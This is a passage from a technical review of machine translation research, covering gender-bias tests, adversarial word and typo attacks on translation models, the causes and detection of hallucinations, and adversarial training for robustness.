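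Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model used the pronoun to choose the gender of a job title, because a model that always writes the masculine form gets half of a balanced test right. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested English-to-Italian models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "he" and "she". A model gets credit only if it gives the job title the right gender in both. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to LLMs and replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender a model chooses without a gendered pronoun.

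The first three models in the table are encoder-decoder models. Llama 2 is a general LLM from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on data that included translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained on translation instructions.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Both sentences right | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | – |
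| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama 2 got nearly half of the sentences right but used the pronoun correctly in only about one pair in eight. It usually chose the masculine form, and it never wrote the feminine form of "mechanic". *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) notes that readers and models may link a pronoun to the subject of the sentence or to the most recent noun. Both sentences in a pair have the same subject and word order, so neither tendency can explain a difference between their translations.

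TowerInstruct seems to use the pronoun more than Llama 2 does. It got the gender right in both sentences of 36.7% of pairs, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2, and a model that ignores the pronoun should give both sentences the same gender. Its accuracy was higher than Llama 2's for women (52.0% vs. 23.3%) but lower for men (72.9% vs. 80.8%), which could partly reflect a weaker preference for masculine forms.

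These LLMs are small and old by today's standards, but some evidence shows that the problem persisted in 2025. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) describes a similar test for German that found gender bias in five translation models and a general LLM. In September 2025, ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" for a male housekeeper when translating into Italian, although one example can't show how often it makes such mistakes.

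### Where a change does the most damage

The position of a changed word affects translation quality too. In *An Empirical Study on Adversarial Attack on NMT*, Zeng and Xiong (2021) attacked Transformers that translated between English and either Chinese or Japanese. They replaced words with similar ones around ten evenly spaced points in each source sentence. Changes near the start of the sentence lowered the BLEU score most, and later changes lowered it progressively less.

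Their explanation is that the decoder writes from left to right, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. In the worst case, the rest of the translation is fluent but has little to do with the source, which is called a hallucination. To test this, Zeng and Xiong gave the decoder the human translation so far, with some words replaced, and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly. Accuracy was lowest when the replaced words were near the start.

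The model's design almost guarantees this result, because the earlier a wrong word appears in the translation, the more later predictions it can affect. The result confirms that errors in the translation can spread, but it doesn't show that this is why changes at the start of the *source* do more damage. The encoder reads the whole source sentence before the decoder writes anything, so the design doesn't favour any source position.

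Zeng and Xiong therefore needed to show that the first source words mainly affect the first translated words. They used attention weights, which measure how much information a Transformer draws from each of the other words when it processes a given word. In both language pairs, the model gave most weight to words near the start of the source when it wrote the first word of the translation.

They also built an attack based on this idea. It was more likely to replace source words with higher attention weights for the first translated word. In English-to-Chinese translation, this lowered the BLEU score to 17.4, compared with 19.2 when all positions were equally likely to be chosen. Choosing positions by the size of the gradient was less effective than choosing them at random, with a BLEU score of 22.2. This gradient version estimated only how important each position was, whereas the gradient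 attacks of Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the effect of each specific replacement.

The advantage of 1.8 points over random choice fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The first words of a sentence often name its subject, and mistranslating the subject might do more damage whatever order the model writes in. Training a model that writes from right to left would test this directly. If the order of writing is the cause, the most damaging changes should move to the words that align with the end of the translation. Zeng and Xiong didn't run this test, and they studied only two language pairs.

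### From a cue to a mechanism

Even when an attack clearly identifies a cue, different mechanisms could produce the same error. In the "large boot" example, the word "large" may change how the encoder represents "boot", so that the decoder receives the wrong meaning. Or the encoder may represent "boot" correctly, and the decoder may still choose the wrong noun. German puts the adjective before the noun, so the decoder had already written "den großen" (the large) when it chose the noun. It may have chosen "Stiefel" because that word followed "großen" more often in the training data than "Kofferraum" did.

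To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could give the model the original sentence, without "large", but force the translation to include "den großen" before the noun. If the model writes "Stiefel", the decoder's learned patterns are enough to cause the error. If it writes "Kofferraum", the problem is more likely in how the model processes the source.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) used a related method to separate the influence of the source from the decoder's habits in speech translation models. It estimated which gender the decoder prefers independently of the audio. In the Transformers, the average preference for masculine forms was between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the language, although masculine forms made up only 0.68 to 0.71 of the training examples. Conformers, another type of model, had a weaker masculine preference but relied on it more because they made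 less use of the audio. The same output bias can therefore come from different balances between the source and the decoder's habits.

Attention weights are not enough to find the mechanism. In Manna and colleagues' comparison of LLMs, one part of the model gave the feminine pronoun an attention weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came with TowerBase, which was no better than Llama 2 at using pronouns. Either the extra attention had no effect, or TowerBase picked up the information and then didn't use it. Manna and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and the same is true of Belinkov and Bisk's measurements of filter weights.

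An intervention inside the model can settle the question. Manna and colleagues (2025) recommended activation patching. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes. If copying the activations of one component restores the original output, that component carries information that affects the output.

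Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used this method to study how LLMs translate whole sentences. Their prompts contained five example translations and a new sentence to translate. They spoiled the examples in one of two ways: by replacing the translations with correct ones in various other languages, or with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then ran the model on a spoiled prompt, but replaced the activation of one attention head with its average value for good prompts. An attention head is one of the many parts of a Transformer that compute attention separately. Its importance is the change in the log-probability of the correct next token y:

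$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{spoiled, patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{spoiled})$$

Only 5 to 10 attention heads, fewer than 1% of the total, made a large difference. The heads that identified the target language were mostly different from those that preserved the meaning. When Lasnier and colleagues added the heads' average activations to a model that had received no instruction to translate, it translated about as well as a model with instructions. Switching these heads off did much more damage than switching off the same number of random heads.

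This is strong evidence about what makes a model translate and what determines the language it translates into. But the source sentence was the same in both prompts, so the experiment can't explain why a small change to the source causes a translation with the wrong word sense or gender.

*RomanLens* (2025) comes closer, because it changes the source word. It describes taking activations from a prompt that asks for a translation of "elephant" and copying them into a prompt that asks for the Hindi translation of the French word for "sun". If the copied activations carry the meaning, the model should write the Hindi word for "elephant". *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same kind of experiment. Both papers study single words, so no surrounding sentence can mislead the model.

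The pairs of sentences about "he" and "she" would be well suited to this method. Suppose a researcher measures how strongly a model prefers "la bibliotecaria" (a female librarian) to "il bibliotecario" (a male one) as a difference in log-probability, m. Let m be 2 for the sentence with "she" and −3 for the one with "he". The researcher then runs the "he" sentence with one activation copied from the "she" sentence, and m rises to 1. The share of the difference that this activation accounts for is

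$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{he}}}{m_{\text{she}} - m_{\text{he}}} = \frac{1 - (-3)}{2 - (-3)} = 0.8$$

A result of 0.8 still needs a control, since inserting any outside activation might disturb the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) compares activations copied from the same sentence with activations copied from a different one. For gender, a useful control would be an activation from an unrelated sentence that also contains "she". If it works equally well, the activation carries gender in general; otherwise, the effect depends on something in the particular sentence.

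The "large boot" example is harder to study in this way because the extra word shifts every later token by one position. The researcher could avoid this by comparing "large" with another adjective that leaves the translation correct, which would also show whether "large" does more harm than other adjectives. The researcher would then have to test the same activations on other ambiguous words, because a component that explains one error may play no part in others.

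These results don't show how common the errors are. Emelin and colleagues chose their strongest attacks from about 500,000 altered subtitle sentences and 3.9 million altered news sentences, so the attacks' success rates don't apply to ordinary text. Their random sample is a better guide. The best models chose the wrong sense in at least 4% of its sentences, but the sample includes only sentences with an ambiguous noun from their list. WinoMT has a similar limit, because its sentences follow fixed templates and half of its gendered roles go against stereotypes, probably a much larger share than in the texts people usually translate.

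## Why can a small change produce a translation unrelated to the source?

A small edit sometimes makes the whole translation unrelated to the source. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an English-to-Chinese model. The source said that Republicans Abroad were not running a similar election and would have no delegates at the convention, and the model translated it well. The researchers then deleted five letters, so that the text began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". The model's Chinese output now meant that the administrators of a comment section may keep or delete any comment.

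In a hallucination under perturbation, a slight change to the source turns an adequate translation into one that has almost nothing in common with it. A natural hallucination occurs on unaltered text. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about pizza production reaching 30 million that was translated as a rambling sentence naming the United States three times. Natural hallucinations are usually too rare to collect easily, so many researchers study the ones they can cause, which helps explain natural ones only if the two kinds are alike.

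### One extra token

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018, cited in later work as Lee and colleagues) found in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that adding one token to the source was often enough to produce an unrelated translation. According to a blog post titled *Hallucination*, they chose the token from the 100 most common, the 100 least common, 100 random tokens from in between, or punctuation marks. They put it at the start of the sentence, at the end, just before the last token, or at a random place in the middle.

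They scored translations from 0 to 1 with a version of BLEU that counts only single words and pairs of words. They tested only sentences whose original translation scored above 0.09 against the reference. They counted the translation of an altered sentence as a hallucination if it scored no more than 0.01 against the original translation, which means the two shared almost no words.

The model hallucinated on 73% of the sentences in a German-to-English test set when it always chose the most probable next token, and on 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and picks the best at the end. These are presumably the shares of sentences where at least one insertion caused a hallucination, since the attack tries many tokens on each sentence. Any given insertion would be much less likely to cause one. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer.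 A very small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time, although it translated poorly to begin with.

The blog post is inconsistent about which position worked best, but Raunak and colleagues read the original tests as showing that the start of the sentence was the most reliable. In a normal translation, the decoder's attention moves across the source as the decoder produces the output. Xu and colleagues report that when the model hallucinated, it kept attending to the same few source tokens throughout.

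Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable, so that a small difference in its internal state would grow with every step. Their attempts to fix this were inconclusive. When they rebuilt the network from units that cannot behave chaotically, it hallucinated more. Adding a perturbed copy of every training sentence worked best, but it mainly protected the model against the types of token and the positions seen in training.

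### Memorised sentences

Raunak and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that a model hallucinates most easily on sentences it has memorised. Memorising can be useful when a kind of sentence is too rare for the model to learn a general rule. If an extra token stops the source from matching the memorised sentence, the model has no rule for translating it.

To measure memorisation, they trained ten Transformers on random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs from TED talks. Each subset contained about 101,000 pairs, so on average about six models had seen a given pair and four had not. Let M be the chrF score of a model's translation of the source sentence in pair i, measured against the translation in the training data. The memorisation value is the difference between two averages:

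$$\text{mem}(i) = \overline{M}_{\text{trained with } i} - \overline{M}_{\text{trained without } i}$$

If the models that had seen the pair averaged 0.95 and the others averaged 0.25, the value would be 0.70. One of the highest real values, 0.94, was for "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam". Its translation in the training data is "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", which nobody could work out from other sentences.

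They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and put each of 30 common tokens at the start of every sentence. At least one token made the model hallucinate on 51 of the memorised sentences, but on only one of the others. In total, the model hallucinated in 431 of 3,000 attempts on the memorised sentences and in one of 3,000 on the others.

The gap is large, but it depends on the measure of memorisation. With BLEU in place of chrF, the counts were 42 and 2 sentences, and with only exact matches to the training translation, they were 8 and 4. The examples of memorised sentences are also odd, and several consist of a few repeated words. A model might handle such sentences badly after an edit even if it hadn't memorised them. A better control group would be sentences that are just as odd but have low memorisation values.

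Memorisation also can't directly explain why a model hallucinates on a sentence it has never seen, unless the sentence resembles a memorised one. Both groups came from the training data, whereas Agarwal and colleagues caused hallucinations on test sentences.

### Mismatched training pairs

Raunak and colleagues attribute natural hallucinations to training pairs in which the target sentence does not translate the source. Programs that match up texts from the web can easily produce such pairs. To test this, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the TED data, about 12% of the total, and read the resulting models' translations of 21 German sentences. A model trained without the mismatched pairs hallucinated on none of the sentences.

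In one version of the experiment, the training data paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated German sentences. The model hallucinated on nine of the 21 test sentences, and eight of its outputs were exact copies of English sentences from the training data. For example, it translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". In another version, the training data paired each of the 21 German sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated English ones. The model had no consistent translation to learn, and its output for 16 of them repeated words over and over.

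Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The BLEU score on the normal test set was 33.65 without the wrong pairs and between 33.26 and 34.03 with them.

These models had unusually bad data, but Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) found the same mechanism in real systems. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, they report that several models produced the same toxic sentences for many different sources. When they searched the web texts behind the training data, they found reference translations that matched the toxic output exactly. A smaller model trained to imitate one of the large ones had copied its toxic hallucinations. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) suggests that, when translating into languages with little training data, such smaller models may hallucinate less if they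 are trained on randomly sampled outputs of the larger model rather than on its most probable outputs.

The Chinese notice about comments may also come from mismatched pairs in the training data, since websites repeat such notices on many pages. If so, the model learned the notice from bad data, and the missing letters only triggered it.

### Does the model stop using the source?

During training, the decoder continues a correct human translation, but in use it has to continue its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. After a bad start, the decoder may keep producing fluent text that fits what it has already written but not the source. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that exposure bias contributed to hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that a training method that avoids it could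 reduce them.

If this explanation is right, a hallucinating model should depend less on the source and more on what it has already written. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) presents a way to measure this. The method starts at the predicted token with a total of 1 and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, if a neuron with a share of 0.6 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, those two get 0.45 and 0.15.

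When the method reaches the input, every source token xᵢ and every token yⱼ that the decoder has already written has a share R. The total is still 1 at each step t:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

If the contributions of the source tokens add up to 0.7, the source accounts for 70% of the prediction. According to Voita's summary, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, models with exposure bias rely too much on the words they have already generated, and models trained on more data rely more on the source.

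When Voita and colleagues also made a model continue random text in the target language, the source's share was lower than with correct translations. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a similar result with another measure, ALTI+. The researchers caused hallucinations by inserting an unknown token into the partial translation, and the model then made little use of the source.

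In both experiments, however, the researchers had altered the translation rather than the source, so Xu and colleagues perturbed 50,000 English source sentences from their model's training data. They deleted letters, capitalised the first letters of words at random, or inserted a token at the start. They kept the pairs of translations in which the original sentence's was reasonable and the perturbed sentence's was almost completely different. This gave them 623 hallucinations from deleted letters, 270 from capital letters and 1,307 from inserted tokens.

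The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1. In a sound translation, the most important source tokens change as the decoder moves through the sentence, but in the hallucinations they stayed nearly the same from step to step. Most of them were near the start of the source, even when the misspellings were elsewhere.

To quantify this, Xu and colleagues cut each output into segments of one to three tokens, averaged the source contributions within each segment, and measured how similar the averages of neighbouring segments were. By this measure, repetitive hallucinations were 3.16 standard deviations more static than sound translations, and fluent ones were 2.16 more static. With attention weights instead, the fluent ones appeared 1.10 standard deviations less static than sound translations. The early attention maps were therefore unreliable for fluent hallucinations,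 which are the most likely to fool a reader.

So the model can keep using the source and still produce an unrelated translation. These are correlations, though, and the static pattern may result from the hallucination rather than cause it. The encoder may also be involved. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) found that hallucinations often accompany poor encoder representations, especially of individual tokens. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports that hallucinations often occurred on sentences with rare or unknown tokens. That could explain why misspellings can cause hallucinations, since they break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. It doesn't explain why inserting a very common token can also cause them, so there is probably more than one cause.

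### Can a detector trained on attacks find natural hallucinations?

Xu and colleagues used the static pattern to build a hallucination detector, a network with fewer than 400 parameters. Its nine inputs describe how static the source contributions are and how much the first and last source tokens contribute. They trained it on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations caused by perturbing the source.

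They then tested the detector on translations of unaltered text. Bilingual readers had labelled 189 of the 423 German-to-English translations of EU legislation as hallucinations, and 111 of the 408 English-to-Chinese translations of TED talks. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hallucinations that the detector found.

| Detector | German to English | English to Chinese |
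|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| The same features computed from attention | 67.4 | 47.7 |
| COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference | 71.8 | 48.9 |
| XLM-R trained on artificial mismatches | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| Counting repeated phrases | 53.7 | 66.9 |

Given a random hallucination and a random other translation, the source-contribution detector ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 91.4% of the time in German and 96.5% in Chinese. Its F1 scores fell to 50.7 and 58.3 without the measure of how static the contributions are. Xu and colleagues had found static contributions in hallucinations under perturbation, and the detector relied mainly on the same symptom to identify natural ones. This is the best evidence that the two kinds of hallucination are similar.

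The resemblance isn't complete. The detector could miss unrelated output when the model had mistranslated a long stretch of rare words, because the model's internal behaviour looked normal. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove a similar cause, since a memorised sentence and a mismatched training pair could both leave the decoder stuck on a few source tokens.

The test was also easier than real use because hallucinations made up 27% to 45% of the examples. On the German test, the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of the translations that were not hallucinations. If only one translation in 1,000 were a hallucination, a detector with that error rate would raise about 900 false alarms in 10,000 translations and find seven or eight of the 10 hallucinations. The actual number of false alarms should be lower, since most of the test translations had been chosen for their low scores.

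Xu and colleagues tested the detector on a harder case, 10,000 ordinary news sentences. Of the 20 translations it rated most suspicious, nine were hallucinations. When they flagged a translation only if a second detector agreed, eight of the nine flagged translations were hallucinations. Nobody read all 10,000 translations, so the number of missed hallucinations is unknown.

### Large multilingual models and LLMs

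The models in the studies above each handled one language pair. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the M2M family, whose models translate between 100 languages, along with SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest of them, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. For the perturbation test, they altered English sentences with misspellings, capital letters and inserted tokens, then had the models translate them into 31 languages. They also measured natural hallucinations, which occur when the source has not been altered, in 64 translation directions into and out of English.

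The table shows the average percentage of translations that were hallucinations.

| Model | Low-resource, perturbed | Low-resource, natural | Mid-resource, perturbed | Mid-resource, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 0.261 | 15.20 | 0.140 | 0.254 |
| M2M, medium | 0.083 | 12.53 | 0.035 | 0.110 |
| M2M, large | 0.296 | 11.22 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| SMaLL100 | 0.213 | 2.352 | 0.009 | 0.055 |
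| ChatGPT | 0.059 | – | 0.183 | – |

In high-resource languages, both kinds of hallucination were almost absent. Unaltered text caused far more hallucinations than altered text, but the two tests used different sentences. The perturbation test used only the best fifth of the sentences that all the models translated acceptably. The natural test included every sentence, and a few language pairs with very high rates raised the averages. For the large M2M model, the median across low-resource pairs was 2.19%, while the average was 11.22%.

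The choice of model also affected the two kinds of hallucination differently. In low-resource languages, natural hallucinations became less frequent as the M2M models grew, but hallucinations under perturbation did not. SMaLL100 had only about a fifth as many natural hallucinations as the large M2M model but nearly as many under perturbation. The perturbed rates are so low that they may reflect only a handful of cases, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds have different causes, but it is a good reason not to use an attack to predict how often a model will hallucinate on ordinary text.

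ChatGPT often wrote in the wrong language, added extra text or declined to translate, but it never got stuck repeating characters, as the M2M models often did. In one case it responded that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Most of its hallucinations disappeared when the researchers asked again. Because ChatGPT's output was partly random, some of these failures might have happened without any perturbation, and the researchers' test could not separate them from failures that the perturbation caused.

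The study doesn't report rates of natural hallucinations for ChatGPT because its main detector, based on ALTI+, needs access to a model's internals, as does Xu and colleagues' detector. For closed models, people have to read the output or use cruder checks. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators read translations by five LLMs between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India, with 200 sentences in each direction. They typically found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of the translations, and in 12.6% to 13.8% when the prompt included guidance about the dialect. These rates don't show that the LLMs are worse than M2M, because they come from human readers, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues counted natural hallucinations with automatic detectors.

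The problem is much more severe for some languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes a preliminary reading of LLM translations from several low-resource languages. Hallucinations were common in Dinka and Kanuri, and in many cases the model invented the translations for an entire set of medical conversations. Some of the output was racist, sexist or violent, or spread misinformation. Many hallucinations had religious themes, perhaps because religious texts make up much of the translated material in such languages.

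In a few cases, the invented text centred on one key word from the source. This looks like the pattern in Xu and colleagues' model, where a few source tokens influenced the whole output. However, the researchers only read the translations and did not measure source contributions. The LLMs also hallucinated on unperturbed text, because the languages were so poorly covered.

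## Does training against a model's worst cases make it more robust?

Training a translation model on its own worst cases makes it much more robust to the kind of attack used in training, usually with little loss of quality on clean text. It helps far less with other kinds of corrupted text. Training on random edits, which take less compute to generate, sometimes works nearly as well.

### The training objective

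In its strict form, adversarial training lowers the adversarial risk, which is the average loss on the most damaging version of each sentence. If A(x) is the set of edited versions of x that an attacker may use, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the developer's problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\Big]$$

The attacker looks for the edits that maximize the model's loss, and the developer adjusts the parameters to minimize the resulting loss. The developer can't find the worst edits once and reuse them, because every update to the parameters can change which edit is worst.

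With text, finding the exact maximum takes far too long. The French-to-English training set of Ebrahimi and colleagues has about 235,000 sentence pairs. If each sentence had 1,740 versions with one replaced letter, like the ten-word sentence described earlier, a single pass through the data would require about 400 million loss computations. A(x) is also hard to define, because no program can reliably tell which edits preserve the meaning. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, call the exact solution intractable and use gradients to pick edits that are probably harmful. So in practice, models train on bad cases that are not necessarily the worst.

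### Training on gradient-chosen typos

Ebrahimi and colleagues limited the computation by using one-shot search, which edits every word at once. They mixed replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps in the proportions found in real misspellings. These four operations account for 80% of the natural errors in their German data, 70% in French and 64% in Czech. They made new edits on every pass through the data. They kept the clean sentences in training because the model needed them to translate clean text well. Training took about three times as long as normal.

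The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation, with a row for each kind of training text. The random edits use the same four operations but no gradients.

| Training text | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Full scrambling | Random edits | White-box attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
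| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Scrambling + typos + natural | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| Gradient-chosen + scrambling + natural | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

(The paper prints 15.95 as the average for the first row, but the scores in that row average 14.30.)

Training on gradient-chosen edits raised the score under the white-box attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.4 points. The clean-text score did not fall in German and fell by about 0.9 points in Czech. However, the test used the same one-shot attack as the training. A slower search might still find edits that break the trained model, and these experiments did not include attacks that remove or insert a chosen word.

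The same model scored 7.78 on fully scrambled words, barely better than the 4.75 of the model trained on clean text. It had been trained with one edit per word, which is very different from a complete shuffle, so it wasn't prepared for one. On natural errors the model gained 4.5 points, about a third of the gain from training on natural errors.

To cover more kinds of damage, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model half on gradient-chosen edits and half on a mixture of natural errors and scrambled words. It had the best average, 32.30, and lost nothing on clean text. But this average mostly reflects training on the same kinds of error as the tests. On keyboard typos, the only kind in the table it had not directly trained on, the mixed model scored 29.36, while the model trained on gradient-chosen edits alone scored 31.18. The same happened in German and Czech.

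A developer therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of damage matter and train on all of them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit for LLMs in general, where adversarial training strengthens robustness to the types of attack used during training.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also argue that training on harder examples protects a model against weaker noise. In their results, the model trained on gradient-chosen edits scored higher than the one trained on random edits on natural errors (23.65 vs. 21.59) and keyboard typos (31.18 vs. 28.48). But the model trained on random edits apparently saw no clean text, which may explain its lower scores. The white-box comparison is even less fair to that model, because its test sentences already contained random edits before the attack began, while the attack on the gradient-trained model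 started from clean text.

### Attacking the source and the translation

Cheng and colleagues attacked the model by replacing whole words in both the source sentence and the partial translation that the decoder reads during training. This trains the decoder to recover from mistakes.

It starts by choosing a quarter of the source words at random. For each one, a language model that reads the context on both sides proposes the ten words most likely to fit there. The method then computes the gradient g_i of the translation loss at the original word x_i and chooses the candidate w whose embedding lies most nearly in the direction of that gradient:

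$$x'_i = \arg\max_{w}\ \cos\big(e(w) - e(x_i),\ g_i\big)$$

The cosine measures direction and ignores distance. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were (1, 0). One candidate would change the embedding by (0.3, 0.1) and another by (2, 2). Their cosines are about 0.95 and 0.71, so the method picks the first. The attacks described earlier would pick the second, because their gradient estimate predicts that it would raise the loss by 2, compared with 0.3 for the first.

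Next, the method replaces half of the words in the decoder's input, mainly those that the model's attention weights link to the changed source words. The candidates come from a mixture of predictions from a target-language model and the translation model, and the method again uses the gradient to choose among them. Finally, the model is trained to predict the correct translation y from the altered source x′ and the altered partial translation z′, which adds −log p(y | x′, z′) to the normal loss on the clean pair. Finding the replacements added at most 20% to the training time of a standard Transformer, far less than the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues did.

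The method improved translation of *clean* text. In Chinese-to-English translation, the BLEU score rose by 2.25 points on average over the validation set and five test sets. In English-to-German, it rose from 27.30 to 28.34 for a standard Transformer and from 28.40 to 30.01 for a larger one.

To test robustness, Cheng and colleagues replaced some words in the Chinese sentences with similar ones. They made 100 noisy versions of each sentence and kept the one that a language model scored as most natural. The table gives BLEU scores by the share of words replaced. It includes stability training, an earlier method from *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that trains the encoder and decoder to behave similarly on a sentence and its perturbed version.

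| Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 |
| Stability training | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 |
| Doubly adversarial | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 |

With 15% of the words replaced, the doubly adversarial model scored 4.2 points higher than the standard one, but it was already 2.4 points ahead on clean text. The noise lowered its score by 7.1 points, compared with 7.3 for stability training and 8.9 for standard training, so its lead over stability training comes mostly from better translation in general. However, the noise changed its translations less. Cheng and colleagues compared each model's translations of the noisy sentences with its translations of the clean ones, and the BLEU scores were 60.7 for doubly adversarial training, 56.1 for stability training and 52.5 for standard training.

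Attacking the source contributed little to the improvement on clean text. On the Chinese validation set, altering only the source raised the score from 44.59 to 45.23, while altering only the decoder's input raised it to 46.26. Altering half of the source words, with the decoder's input unchanged, lowered the score from 44.59 to 44.25. This suggests that the model benefited mainly from practice at continuing a flawed translation. Cheng and colleagues didn't report the same breakdown for noisy text, where attacking the source may matter more.

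The same three researchers and a colleague later criticised the altered sentences as unnatural. *AdvAug* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the kind of error they wanted to prevent. A Chinese sentence called it a miracle that a plane had not damaged homes or a hospital. When they replaced the word for "or" with a near-synonym, a Transformer's translation changed from "did not touch down at home or hospital" to "landed at home and hospital".

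AdvAug makes two adversarial versions of a sentence, x′ and x″, and blends their embeddings word by word:

$$e(\tilde{x}_i) = \lambda\, e(x'_i) + (1-\lambda)\, e(x''_i)$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, so two altered sentences can supply any number of blends. The blended words don't exist in any language, but the network can process them because it works with embeddings. AdvAug also blends the two altered translations in the decoder's input. It then trains the model to predict the same word probabilities for the blend as for the original sentence, which worked better than training on the correct words directly. Blending different training sentences helped only slightly on its own, but it added to the gain from blending adversarial ones.

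Across three language pairs, AdvAug improved on the standard Transformer by up to 4.9 BLEU points and on the 2019 method by up to 3.3, though the typical gain was smaller.

### When an edit makes the translation wrong

Adversarial training assumes that the old translation is still correct after the edit. Cheng and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee this, because a word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original. Their paper opens with a Chinese sentence in which they changed "he" to "she", and treats this as a small change that keeps the meaning. Pairing the new sentence with the old translation would teach the model to write "he" for "she". Many models already rely too little on pronouns when they choose a gender, so this training could make that weakness worse.

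The usual tests wouldn't reveal the harm. If a test also replaces words but still scores the output against the original reference translation, a model that ignores the replacement scores higher than one that translates it correctly.

Michel and colleagues tested whether attacks that preserve the meaning make better training data. They mixed the loss on the original sentence x with the loss on its perturbed version x̂:

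$$L' = (1-\alpha)\big(-\log p(y \mid x)\big) + \alpha\big(-\log p(y \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

With α = 1 the model trains only on perturbed sentences, and with α = 0.5 original and perturbed sentences count equally. Each perturbed sentence had three edits, all chosen from one set of gradients, which kept training time to less than twice the normal. The table shows the results for French to English. Damage is the share of its chrF score that a model loses when an attacker swaps letters.

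| Training | α | BLEU on clean text | Damage from letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | – | 35.28 | 23.6% |
| Replacement by any word | 1 | 33.96 | 25.7% |
| Replacement by any word | 0.5 | 35.25 | 24.9% |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 35.33 | 15.7% |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 35.63 | 16.1% |

Training only on unrestricted replacements lowered the score on clean text by 1.3 points in French, 1.4 in Czech and 1.6 in German. Michel and colleagues attribute this to wrong training pairs, and the drop nearly disappeared when the model also saw the original sentences. Training on letter swaps had almost no effect on the clean-text score.

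The comparison of damage is less informative because the test used only letter swaps, which favours the model trained on them. The model also took whole words from a fixed vocabulary as input, and the attack produced only misspellings outside that vocabulary. Every misspelled word therefore became the same "unknown word" token, which removed the meaning a human reader could still recognise. So the experiment shows that a missing word does less harm in training than a misleading one, but not that the model learned to recognise misspelled words.

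### Are worst cases better than random changes?

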